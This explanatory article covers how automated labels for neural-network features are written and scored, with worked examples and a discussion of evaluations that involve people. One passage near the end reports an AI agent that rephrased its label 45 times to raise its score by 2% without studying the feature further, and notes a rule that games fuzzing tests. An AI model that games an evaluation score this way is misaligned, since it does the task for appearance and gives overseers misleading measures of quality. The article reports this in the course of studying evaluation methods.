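# Measuring whether automated feature labels are useful to people and in downstream tasks

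## What is an automated feature label, and how is it scored?

An automated feature label is a language model's short description of what makes one small part of a neural network active. Two real examples are "cities" and "lens". Modern networks have far more parts than people could describe by hand, so researchers use language models both to write the labels and to score them. A score normally measures how well the label predicts when the part becomes active, not whether a person can use the label.

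Automated feature labels come from interpretability research, which tries to understand what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) distinguishes behavioural methods, which treat a model as a black box and compare its inputs with its outputs, from mechanistic methods, which examine the numbers the model computes in between. Researchers who use mechanistic methods soon need names for what they find in those numbers.

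### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers then computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is one fixed position in a layer's list. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers can run a lot of text through the model and look at the tokens where the neuron's activation is high.

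A single neuron sometimes represents a single concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates strongly on the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone changes its value by hand. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than a layer has dimensions (Zhang and Wang, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026), so several concepts have to share neurons.

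A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to undo this sharing. It takes the activations x of one layer at one token, expands them into a much longer list f, and rebuilds the original from that list:

f = ReLU(Ex + b),  x̂ = Df + c

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Training sets the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. The training objective balances keeping x̂ close to x against keeping the number of non-zero entries in f small. Each entry of f is a feature. Its value at a token is how strongly the feature fires there, and the matching column of D is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE that expands the 3,584 activations at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b, an open-weight model from Google, into 16,384 features.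 Typically fewer than 1% of an SAE's features are active on any one input.

The training doesn't refer to concepts, so someone has to work out afterwards what a feature stands for, if anything. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and affects how the model expresses it. Most papers on labelling use the word more loosely, for any entry of f, including entries that follow no apparent pattern. Single neurons can be labelled by the same procedure and also count as features.

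### From activating text to a label

Much current work follows the open-source pipeline that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a language model and its SAE, in batches of 256 tokens, and stored where each feature fired. Some features drop out at this stage for lack of evidence. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% never fired on that text, and 30% fired no more than 200 times.

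For each remaining feature, they took 40 snippets of 32 tokens, put delimiters around the tokens on which the feature fired, and listed after each snippet how strongly the feature fired on those tokens. They then asked a language model, called the explainer, to describe concisely what the snippets had in common. Their explainer was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. One feature fired on phrases about returning, circling back and retreating, and the explainer's label for it began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". They estimated that labelling a million features this way would cost 200 dollars.

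A feature's label depends on which snippets are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that the top-activating examples, the inputs on which the feature activates most strongly, give concise labels that fit the strongest cases but miss much of the rest. Snippets from the whole range of activation strengths give labels that cover more, though some are too vague to be informative.

### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

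A second language model, the scorer, then receives the label and some text that the explainer did not see. Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier: given the label alone, a reader should be able to sort passages on which the feature fires from passages on which it does not. Their detection score tests this directly. Suppose that an explainer has labelled a feature "month names", and that the scorer must say of ten new passages whether the feature fires anywhere in each. (The example is invented.)

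| Test passage | Does the feature fire? | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sales fell again in February. | yes | yes |
| She was born in October, on a farm. | yes | yes |
| The lease ends on 31 March. | yes | yes |
| August was too hot for walking. | yes | yes |
| The shops open late during Ramadan. | yes | no |
| April Jones signed the letter. | no | yes |
| The meeting moved to Tuesday. | no | no |
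| Add two cups of flour. | no | no |
| The river flooded the lower field. | no | no |
| He repaired the clock himself. | no | no |

The scorer is right on eight of the ten passages, an accuracy of 0.8, where coin-flipping would average 0.5. It missed the Ramadan passage, which does activate the feature, and this lowers its recall (the share of activating passages it finds). It also said yes to the April Jones passage, which does not activate the feature, and this lowers its precision (the share of its yes answers that are right). A 2024 write-up by EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, illustrates the trade-off between recall and precision with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" would have high recall and low precision, while the narrower label "stop after don't" would have the reverse.

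Real test sets are larger and often unbalanced. In that write-up, EleutherAI drew five activating snippets from each tenth of a feature's activation range and added twenty random snippets on which the feature is silent. A scorer that answered yes to everything would be right on 50 of 70, or 71%. EleutherAI therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating snippets and its accuracy on silent ones, which would give this scorer 0.5. Other groups compute the score differently. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses the area under the ROC curve, which is roughly the chance that an activating passage ranks above a silent one. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures, but a detection score of 0.8 in one paper may not measure the same thing as 0.8 in another.

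Fuzzing tests a label at the level of single tokens. The scorer sees snippets with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those tokens are the ones the feature fires on. In the first passage of the table, a highlight on "February" is correct, but one on "fell" is not. EleutherAI's set for one feature had seventy snippets, fifty with correct highlights and twenty with highlights on randomly chosen tokens. A label that names the right tokens but ignores the context they need can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues advise running both.

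The simulation score is the oldest and most demanding of the three. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, along with the explainer and scorer setup. As Zhang and Wang describe the procedure, GPT-4 received five top-activating excerpts of 64 tokens each, with the activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and wrote a label. GPT-4 then received only the label and predicted the activation of every token, on the same scale, in other excerpts, which were either five random ones or a mixture of five random and five top-activating ones. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations. It is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 when the predictions carry no information.

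For the invented month feature, take the five-token text "Back in June we met":

| | Back | in | June | we | met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Prediction from "month names" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from "words about time" | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is calculated by subtracting each row's average from its entries, multiplying the true and predicted rows token by token, and adding up the products. For the label "month names", the sum is 56. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two rows' sums of squares (45.2 times 80) gives 56 / 60.1, or 0.93. The vaguer label leads the scorer to predict some activation on "Back", which lowers the sum to 44 and the correlation to 0.73. Halving every prediction would change neither result, because correlation depends on whether the scorer predicts the right pattern, not the right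 size.

Bills and colleagues also compared the correlation with a check that takes more compute, in which they replaced the neuron's real values with the simulated ones while the model ran and measured how much the model's output changed. Zhang and Wang interpret the result as evidence that correlation is a reasonable substitute for that check.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) labeled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. According to OpenAI's own summary, just over 1,000 neurons, about one in three hundred, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. These scores are now dated, since they come from raw neurons, many of them presumably polysemantic, and the explainer was that year's GPT-4. Paulo and colleagues later found that SAE features score significantly higher than neurons.

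People moved away from simulation, the older method, mostly because of its price. For 100,000 features with 100 test snippets each, and Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection costs $588 and fuzzing $676. Simulation costs about $3,600 if the scorer can rate all tokens in one pass and $18,700 if it must go token by token. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores. It calls this a sanity check because it does not regard simulation as the truth either.

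All three scores measure whether a language model can predict a feature's activations from the label. A low score may mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no describable pattern, an ambiguity that Paulo and Belrose (2026) aim to remove in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. A high score can also be unreliable. It can shift with the random draw of test snippets, as van der Ben and colleagues report, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a rule that does well on stored fuzzing tests while ignoring the label. Even a score without these defects would not measure how well a person does with the label or whether the label helps with any other task.

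### Labelling in 2026, and who reads the labels

Zhang and Wang name two systems as dominant in current practice, simulation in the style of Bills and colleagues and the detection and fuzzing tests in delphi, Paulo and colleagues' software library. SAEBench, a benchmark suite for comparing SAEs, uses a detection-style test with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Kim and colleagues go further, giving each of their 16,384 features three labels, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label has a fuzzing score, a detection score and an embedding score, which measures whether the label is closer in meaning to snippets that activate the feature than to snippets that don't. Kim and colleagues built their software partly because the nine scores for a feature can conflict.

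Other groups work on the explainer. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits labelling among several language-model agents to cope with polysemantic neurons, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model specifically for labelling. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a less closely related method, the natural language autoencoder. It trains one model to turn activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, fed SAE features to the first model and got passable labels for some of them, in a trial they call "super unscientific".

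Most people who read a feature label probably do so on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform where anyone can browse the features of many models. Each feature's page shows the text that activates it and one or more labels, and visitors can search by label. The site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations in November 2026. Labels for the same feature can look quite different. For one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the label "lens", while o4-mini wrote a full sentence about camera-equipment terms, with "lens" as the strongest trigger and "aperture" and "focal" as related ones.

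Part of that difference is deliberate. The site's older labelling method, adapted from Bills and colleagues, tends to produce long sentences, which are awkward in circuit diagrams. These diagrams show the features that contributed to one output as a network of nodes, and a reader hovers over a node to see its label. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a replacement designed for these diagrams. The new method limits labels to a few words. It also gives the explainer the tokens that the feature makes the model more likely to produce next, and the tokens that came directly after the strongest activation. One feature's label changed from a mixture of locations, political words and code to "cities". Another's changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8", because every token that followed the strongest activation was an 8.

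Labels are also used in audits, where the reader wants to know what a system relies on. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses SAE features to tell machine-written text from human writing, so that a person can read descriptions of the features involved. Kim and colleagues designed their software for researchers who check SAE features before using them in work such as safety auditing. With 16,384 features and 20 stored snippets for each, such a researcher would have more than 300,000 snippets to read, so they will see most features only as labels.

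## What would show that a label is useful?

Someone who calls a feature label good may be making any of four claims:

1. The label matches what a person would write after studying the same feature.
2. People who read the label rate it as clear or helpful.
3. The label lets a reader predict something, such as when the feature fires or what the model will answer.
4. The label improves the result of a real task, such as finding a hidden fault in a model.

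These claims need separate evidence because one can be true of a label when the next is false. For example, a hypothetical feature fires on the names of months, but only where the text sets a deadline, as in "rent is due by 31 March". A person who studies its top-activating examples labels it "months in deadlines", while the explainer labels it "calendrical nomenclature in temporally delimiting contexts". The two labels mean about the same thing, so the explainer's label passes a test of agreement, but most readers would rate it as unclear.

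Suppose the explainer produces the label "month names" instead. Readers like this label, but it leads them to expect the feature to activate on "She was born in October", and it doesn't. With the label "months in deadlines", they can predict the feature's activations well. An investigator who wants to stop the model from inventing deadlines in the emails it drafts uses this label to find the feature and switches it off, but the model keeps inventing them. The feature responds to deadlines in the model's input and has little effect on its output.

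A label can also fail an earlier test and pass a later one. For example, if the explainer detects a pattern that a person missed, its label will differ from the person's but may be more useful.

### Tests with and without people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations by who takes part and what they do. In an application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of an explained model. In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, so researchers can recruit members of the public instead of specialists. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure as a proxy for the explanation's quality.

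Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores are all functionally-grounded. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such measures most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them, but also accept their use for methods that are not yet mature. They ask that a claim match the type of evaluation behind it. By that rule, a detection score of 0.9 supports a claim about how well a language model can sort passages with the label. A claim about auditors needs a study of people doing audits, or something close to it.

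Such studies are slow, and each applies to only one kind of work. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reported that language model researchers rarely did them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveyed work on feature labels specifically. The human evaluations it lists mostly ask people to judge a label, for instance its correctness, readability or plausibility, rather than use it.

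### Simulatability

Simulatability is a measure between a rating and a real task. It is how well a reader with an explanation can predict the behaviour of the thing explained. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran early experiments in which they tried to isolate what the explanation contributes. Undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics had to predict the outputs of two small classifiers, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

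In the forward version of the test, a reader studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. The reader then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the new inputs again. In the counterfactual version, the reader saw an input and the classifier's output, then predicted the output for an edited copy of the input, first without an explanation and then with one.

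Three precautions in this design also apply to tests of labels. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the forward test items, so that an explanation could not give away the answer. They included equal numbers of items that the classifier got right and wrong, so that a reader who always gave the true answer would score no better than chance. They also required a prediction on every item, because otherwise an explanation that covers only a few easy cases can look very accurate.

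Few of the five explanation methods clearly helped. LIME, which lists the parts of an input that pushed the output up or down, raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data but by only 1 point on the reviews. A method that shows a similar known example raised accuracy by 9.5 points on the counterfactual test but had no measurable effect on the forward test. Even with 2,166 responses from 39 user tests, the confidence intervals extended roughly 8 to 13 points either side of each estimate, so the study could have missed modest gains. Everyone made the predictions without explanations first, so some of any gain could come from practice. A study of labels would do better to vary the order.

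Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, adapted the counterfactual test to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. If a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", a reader will infer that it would say the same of penguins. Their measure, which they call precision, is the share of such inferences that match what the model actually answers:

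precision = (inferences that match the model's answer) / (questions on which the explanation implies an answer)

In one case from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca and explained that pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it said it was not. GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on such yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would give 50%. Chen and colleagues did not ask readers to predict the same answers without an explanation, so this figure doesn't show how much the explanations helped. Hong and Roth (2026) added this condition in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* and found that explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models.

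Like these explanations, a feature label generalises from a few snippets to text the reader hasn't seen. But researchers studying labels have to specify what the reader is predicting, because a reader may know exactly when the deadline feature fires without knowing how the model will answer a question about deadlines.

### What to compare the label with

The uplift from a label is the reader's score with the label minus their score without it. The score without the label can come from several different baselines, and comparing against each one addresses a different doubt about whether the label is useful.

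| What the reader gets instead of the label | What a win for the label rules out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The reader could have done as well from general knowledge |
| The label of another feature | Any plausible label would have helped as much |
| The top-activating examples, unlabelled | The examples would have been enough |
| A label written by a person | A person would have written a more useful label |
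| The output of a cheap method that uses no features | The work could have been done without features |

Comparing a label with no label matters most when readers already know a lot about the task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half the test items were ones the classifier had got wrong, so always giving the true class would score 0.5. With only the task description and the class names, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and explanations added little. When the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another with "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor". The average score was 0.712 with either method, and without a baseline both would have looked successful. The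 language models were fairly small and did not reason before answering, and explanations helped them more on a harder task, telling apart similar emotions.

Another way to deal with prior knowledge is to hide the name of the class being recognised. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) showed people pictures of five features that an image classifier used to recognise an unnamed class, and asked them to pick which of three photographs the classifier would match to that class most strongly. People were right 63% of the time for a classifier that used few features per class and 36% of the time for an ordinary one, compared with 33% for guessing.

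Hiding class names has its own risk, however. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, the best-scoring explanation only revealed which name belonged to which number, and contained no information about how the classifier worked.

Comparing a label with one from another feature tests whether its specific content matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) ran a similar test on explanations of answers to reading-comprehension questions. A language model predicted Llama 3's answers to follow-up questions, and exact matches rose by 24.0 percentage points when it could read the reasoning behind Llama 3's first answer. When it used the same reasoning to predict other models' answers, the average rise was still 18.2 points. So roughly three-quarters of the gain probably came from information about the passage that would help with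 any model. In a study of feature labels, the result also depends on which wrong label is used. The label "months in deadlines" would outperform "citation numbers" more easily than it would outperform "month names", which is closer in meaning.

Fewer studies compare labels with unlabelled examples, though this is arguably the most natural comparison for automated labels, which summarise those examples. It corresponds to the baseline in Hase and Bansal's forward test. If people do just as well from twenty snippets alone, the label adds nothing to their understanding. It may still save them time, which matters to someone with thousands of features to check, so a study should record both time and accuracy.

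Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend human-written explanations as a baseline in studies of real tasks. Matching that baseline is a good result for an automated label, provided that both labels beat having no label. If neither label beats having none, better wording is unlikely to help, and the problem is probably the feature or the choice of task.

The last comparison in the table is the only one that tests the features themselves. Instead of searching for a feature by its label, an investigator could search the text for keywords, ask the model directly, or train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a chosen concept from the model's activations. Feldhus and Kopf note reports that SAEs do worse than linear probes. A label might therefore beat every other condition in the table even though another method would be a better choice for the job.

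### Counting the items that change

Suppose that a study has 50 items, each a question about what a feature or a model will do. Each item gets one answer from a reader with the label and one from a comparable reader without it. The numbers here are invented:

| | Right with the label | Wrong with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the label | 22 | 4 |
| Wrong without the label | 14 | 10 |

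Readers get 26 of the 50 items right without the label (52%) and 36 right with it (72%). The uplift is 20 percentage points, or (14 − 4) / 50.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results of this kind, shows whether chance could easily produce such a difference. It ignores the 32 items on which the label made no difference. If the label had no effect at all, each of the other 18 would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, is twice the probability of four or fewer heads in 18 tosses:

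p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2¹⁸ = 8,096 / 262,144 ≈ 0.03

This is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Now suppose that only five items changed, four for the better and one for the worse. The uplift is 6 points, and p = 2 × (1 + 5) / 2⁵ ≈ 0.38, so the result is quite compatible with a useless label, but also with a useful one. With the same proportions over 200 items, the split would be 16 to 4 and p would be about 0.01.

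The uplift alone can hide how often a label misleads readers. If 20 items changed for the better and 10 for the worse, the uplift would again be 20 points, but p would be about 0.10, and the label would have misled readers on a fifth of all items. In their comparison of explanation formats, Hong and Roth report how many predictions improved, stayed the same and got worse, and give an example of each kind of change. In the harmful example, the reader correctly predicted a model's answer to a question about a murder, but after reading the model's reasoning on an earlier question, it predicted that the model would give no answer.

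Uplift also depends on how much room the reader has to improve. In Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions, step-by-step explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by an average of 30 points and a stronger one's by 15, because the stronger model already predicted many answers without help. Some researchers therefore also report the gain as a share of the room for improvement. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), this turns gains of 3.8% to 10.8% into 11.0% to 36.5%. In the invented table, readers made 24 errors without the label and 14 with it, a reduction of 42%.

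### Why not just ask people whether the label helps?

Ratings are much easier to collect than any of this, and they measure the second claim, but there is little evidence that they can replace a test of the third. Hase and Bansal asked their readers to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 according to whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". A method that combined several kinds of explanation got the second-highest average rating on both datasets, but its effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero on either. On the film reviews, an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct prediction. Ratings may therefore be weakly related to accuracy, but not closely enough to identify which explanations work.

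Chen and colleagues found much the same with prose explanations. They asked people how plausible four explanations of the same answer were, and the correlation between these ratings and the explanations' precision was about 0.02. Noisy ratings cannot account for that, since the raters' correlation with one another was almost 0.4.

A person rating the label "month names" can tell that it is short, clear and consistent with the snippets on the page. They cannot tell that the feature does not activate on "She was born in October" unless they see that passage and the feature's activation on it. Good writing may make the problem worse, because nearly all labels from a capable language model will read well. When Hong and Roth had GPT-4o mini turn a list of influential passages into a fluent sentence, the sentence raised exact matches by about 2 points, while a stiff template that quoted the most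 influential sentence raised them by 10 to 17 points.

### One label, one SAE or one tool

A p-value of 0.03 applies only to the population that the study sampled. If all 50 items are passages for a single feature, the result applies only to that feature's label. To draw a conclusion about the labels of a whole SAE, researchers need to sample features at random and count each feature, rather than each passage, as one observation.

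The difference can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the 50 items in the table came from five features with ten passages each, and one feature with an excellent label accounts for ten of the 14 improvements and none of the four losses. The other four features have four improvements and four losses, an uplift of zero. McNemar's test still gives a p-value of 0.03, because it treats the ten passages for one feature as independent. Answers from the same reader aren't independent either. Hase and Bansal allowed for this by recalculating their results on many random redraws of both the readers and the items, which is one reason their confidence intervals are so wide.

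A study's results also depend on how it selected features. Even a random sample of labelled features leaves out those that fired too rarely to get a label. A sample of only features with high automated scores is even less representative of the SAE.

Conclusions about a labelling tool require even more variety, with tests on several SAEs, several models, and more than one kind of task and reader. LIME's gain on income data would have been a poor predictor of its effect on film reviews. Poché and colleagues found small gains from explanations with three of their four language-model readers and the reverse pattern with the fourth. The same limit applies to real tasks. If twenty people use a tool to search one model for one hidden behaviour, the study can't show how well the tool would work on other models or behaviours.

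## Do automated labels and scores agree with people?

A language model might match people at writing labels, judging them, both or neither. These abilities are hard to test separately. If researchers use an automated score to compare a model's labels with a person's, the result depends partly on whether the scorer interprets labels as a person would.

### People and language models as authors

When Bills and colleagues labelled the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023, OpenAI also had contractors write and evaluate labels. OpenAI reported that "even GPT‑4 gives worse explanations than humans", although scores rose with the explainer's capability. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of early work in the field, larger models were also better simulators, the role used to score labels, but still fell short of human performance.

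These results, like the scores from the same project, are dated. By 2024, EleutherAI was reporting that language models' labels for SAE features were similar to those people wrote.

Similarity to a human label can be a misleading measure, though. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the text of automated labels for neurons in image models matched a public collection of human-written descriptions. Labelling every neuron "depictions" scored higher than all the real labelling methods, a result they blame on noise and disagreement among the human annotators. If people describe the same neuron in very different words, a vague label that slightly resembles all of their descriptions can beat a specific one that resembles only a few. Bai and colleagues concluded that the collection was not reliable enough to serve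 as the standard for judging labels.

### A manual check of fifty labels

A person can also study each feature and decide whether its automated label is acceptable. Parkhamchuk and Payne did this in a project for SPAR, a research mentoring programme, and described it in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. They labelled the first 50 features of an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with delphi, the software library of Paulo and colleagues, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. They also obtained a human label for each feature.

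To pass, an automated label had to meet five criteria. It had to account for most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two short sentences, hold up on edge cases and weaker activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed:

| Reason for failing | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input of a feature that seems to be about the output | 7 |
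| False | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

One of the two false labels was "short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". One of the unclear labels was an 89-word list of days of the week and time ranges, a pattern Parkhamchuk and Payne summarise as "temporal information in formal event announcements".

The failure rate depends a lot on the standard. Delphi doesn't show the explainer which tokens a feature promotes, so the seven output-side failures are due more to missing evidence than to poor interpretation. Someone who only wants to know what makes a feature fire might count 12 failures instead of 19. With 19 failures in a sample of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. Parkhamchuk and Payne don't report whether a second person, working independently, would have failed the same labels.

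### Experts against the scorer

Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared labels for 27 features from delphi, an agent, and human interpretability experts. The agent was a language model that could run its own experiments, such as writing sentences to test a hypothesis or steering the model being studied. The experts had Neuronpedia's tools for testing prompts and steering. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the labels for both automated methods and then scored all the labels, including the experts'.

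| Measure | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The post's opening summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for delphi. This mixes two measures, because 58% is the experts' detection score and the other two figures are averages of all three scores. The experts were 27 points behind delphi on detection alone and 16 points behind on the average.

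Either way, the experts' labels scored much lower. But the gap was small on the embedding score, which only compares meanings and doesn't require the scorer to apply the label. This suggests that the experts' labels had the right subject but that the scorer had difficulty applying them.

One feature supports this reading. Delphi's label for it, "The phrase 'so far'", got a detection score of 97.5%. The expert wrote that it fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and this label got 59%.

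The scorer must have rejected many passages that the expert's label plainly covers. That label and delphi's both cover every passage that contains "so far", so the expert's label can do worse only by causing false alarms on passages that contain "thus far" or "to date" and don't activate the feature. Few ordinary passages contain either phrase, so even if the expert was wrong to include both, the mistake could hardly lower the score by 38 points.

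In the same example, the expert's more complete label could not have scored much higher than Delphi's. Delphi's 97.5% implies that nearly all the activating passages in the test contained "so far", so even if the feature also fires on "thus far", including that phrase would have added almost nothing to the expert's score. Running the model on passages that contain the rarer phrases would show whether the feature fires on them.

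The expert's labels for two other features also scored low, probably for different reasons. For a feature that fires on grammatical words in nonstandard uses, the expert's label scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, although Parkhamchuk and Payne found it accurate when they tested it by hand. An uninformative label should score about 50% on a balanced test, so scores this low probably mean that the scorer applied the label backwards, or that it answered no to nearly every item in a test where most of the correct answers were yes. For the other feature, the expert wrote that it anticipates a next token related to applications. This label scored 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for delphi's label. The low score doesn't necessarily mean that the expert or the scorer made a mistake, because detection doesn't test claims about a model's output.

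Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels scored worse because they were thorough. Weaker activations make up more than 98% of all activations and look much noisier than the top ones, so a label that covers them needs qualifications, which make the scorer less accurate. This is plausible for "so far", but I doubt it fully explains the lower scores, and one reason is their own breakdown by type of feature.

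For five of the 27 features, a single token accounted for at least half of the total activation, which should make these features the easiest to describe briefly. The experts averaged 70.0% on them and delphi averaged 89.5%, so some of the experts' labels may have been poor.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the scores have a ceiling, set by how cleanly the SAE separates concepts. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% on the five features most concentrated on one token and 76.7% on the five most diffuse ones. They call this weak evidence, and the experts' low scores don't strengthen it, because a scorer that marks down good labels would produce the same result. Delphi was also below any such ceiling, since a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both delphi and the agent, though Parkhamchuk and Payne regard this as gaming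 the score. The agent did something similar in one run, when it rephrased its label 45 times in a row to gain 2% without investigating the feature any further.

These results cover only 27 features in one layer of one small model, and they come from a forum post that doesn't give the number of experts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also both explainer and scorer, which is a problem because a model may find its own phrasing easiest to apply. A fairer comparison would have people, or at least a different model, sort the passages with each label.

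### Can a language model spot the odd one out?

Paulo and Belrose tested language models as judges without using labels. They consider human evaluation the gold standard, and accept a language model as a substitute only if its judgements correlate strongly with people's.

Intruder detection shows a judge five snippets of 32 tokens. Four activate the same feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Delimiters highlight the activating tokens in the four real examples and random tokens in the intruder. The judge has to pick the intruder, and random guessing is right 20% of the time. A feature's score is the judge's accuracy over many such sets, drawn from each tenth of the feature's activation range.

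The authors served as the human judges and found the intruder 65% of the time on 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Five language models took the same test, and the correlation between their scores and the human ones ranged from 0.64 to 0.84:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
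|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |

To see how well people agree with one another, Paulo and Belrose had two people judge a smaller set of 40 features. The two people's scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated with one person's at 0.86 and with the other's at 0.69. These data are too limited to show whether Claude is practically as good as a second person. Each person saw only three to five sets per feature, and sampling error alone means the correlation between the two people could be from about 0.77 to 0.93.

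The four larger models agreed with one another (0.85 to 0.91) slightly more than with people. Language models may interpret text more like one another than like people, or the difference may come from noise in the human scores. People judged 10 to 20 sets per feature, while the models judged 100. With 15 sets, a person whose true accuracy is 65% will often score 12 percentage points too high or too low.

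A correlation across features also doesn't show whether human and automated scores are equally high. The human judges mostly found features easier than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that the models aren't detecting convoluted patterns that people would miss. They also tried an automated judge that needs much less compute, a small model that only measures how similar snippets are to one another. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the human scores.

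So a strong language model can tell roughly which features have a pattern that a person would notice. Detection and fuzzing test a different ability, which is reading a description and applying it. The scorer in the "so far" example misapplied the label, even though it would easily have spotted an intruder among four passages containing "so far".

### Sorting features into categories

Some research needs only a coarse description of each feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied which kinds of feature best predict activity in the human brain. They gave GPT-4 the 20 tokens that most strongly activate each feature, with some context, and asked for a short description and a category: semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction or other. Two graduate students in computational linguistics then categorised 500 features,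 100 from each of GPT-4's categories.

Guo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The paper doesn't make clear whether its score of 0.81 is for agreement between the two students or between the students and GPT-4. It also reports that the students disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% of features overall and changed 11% of GPT-4's "semantic" labels.

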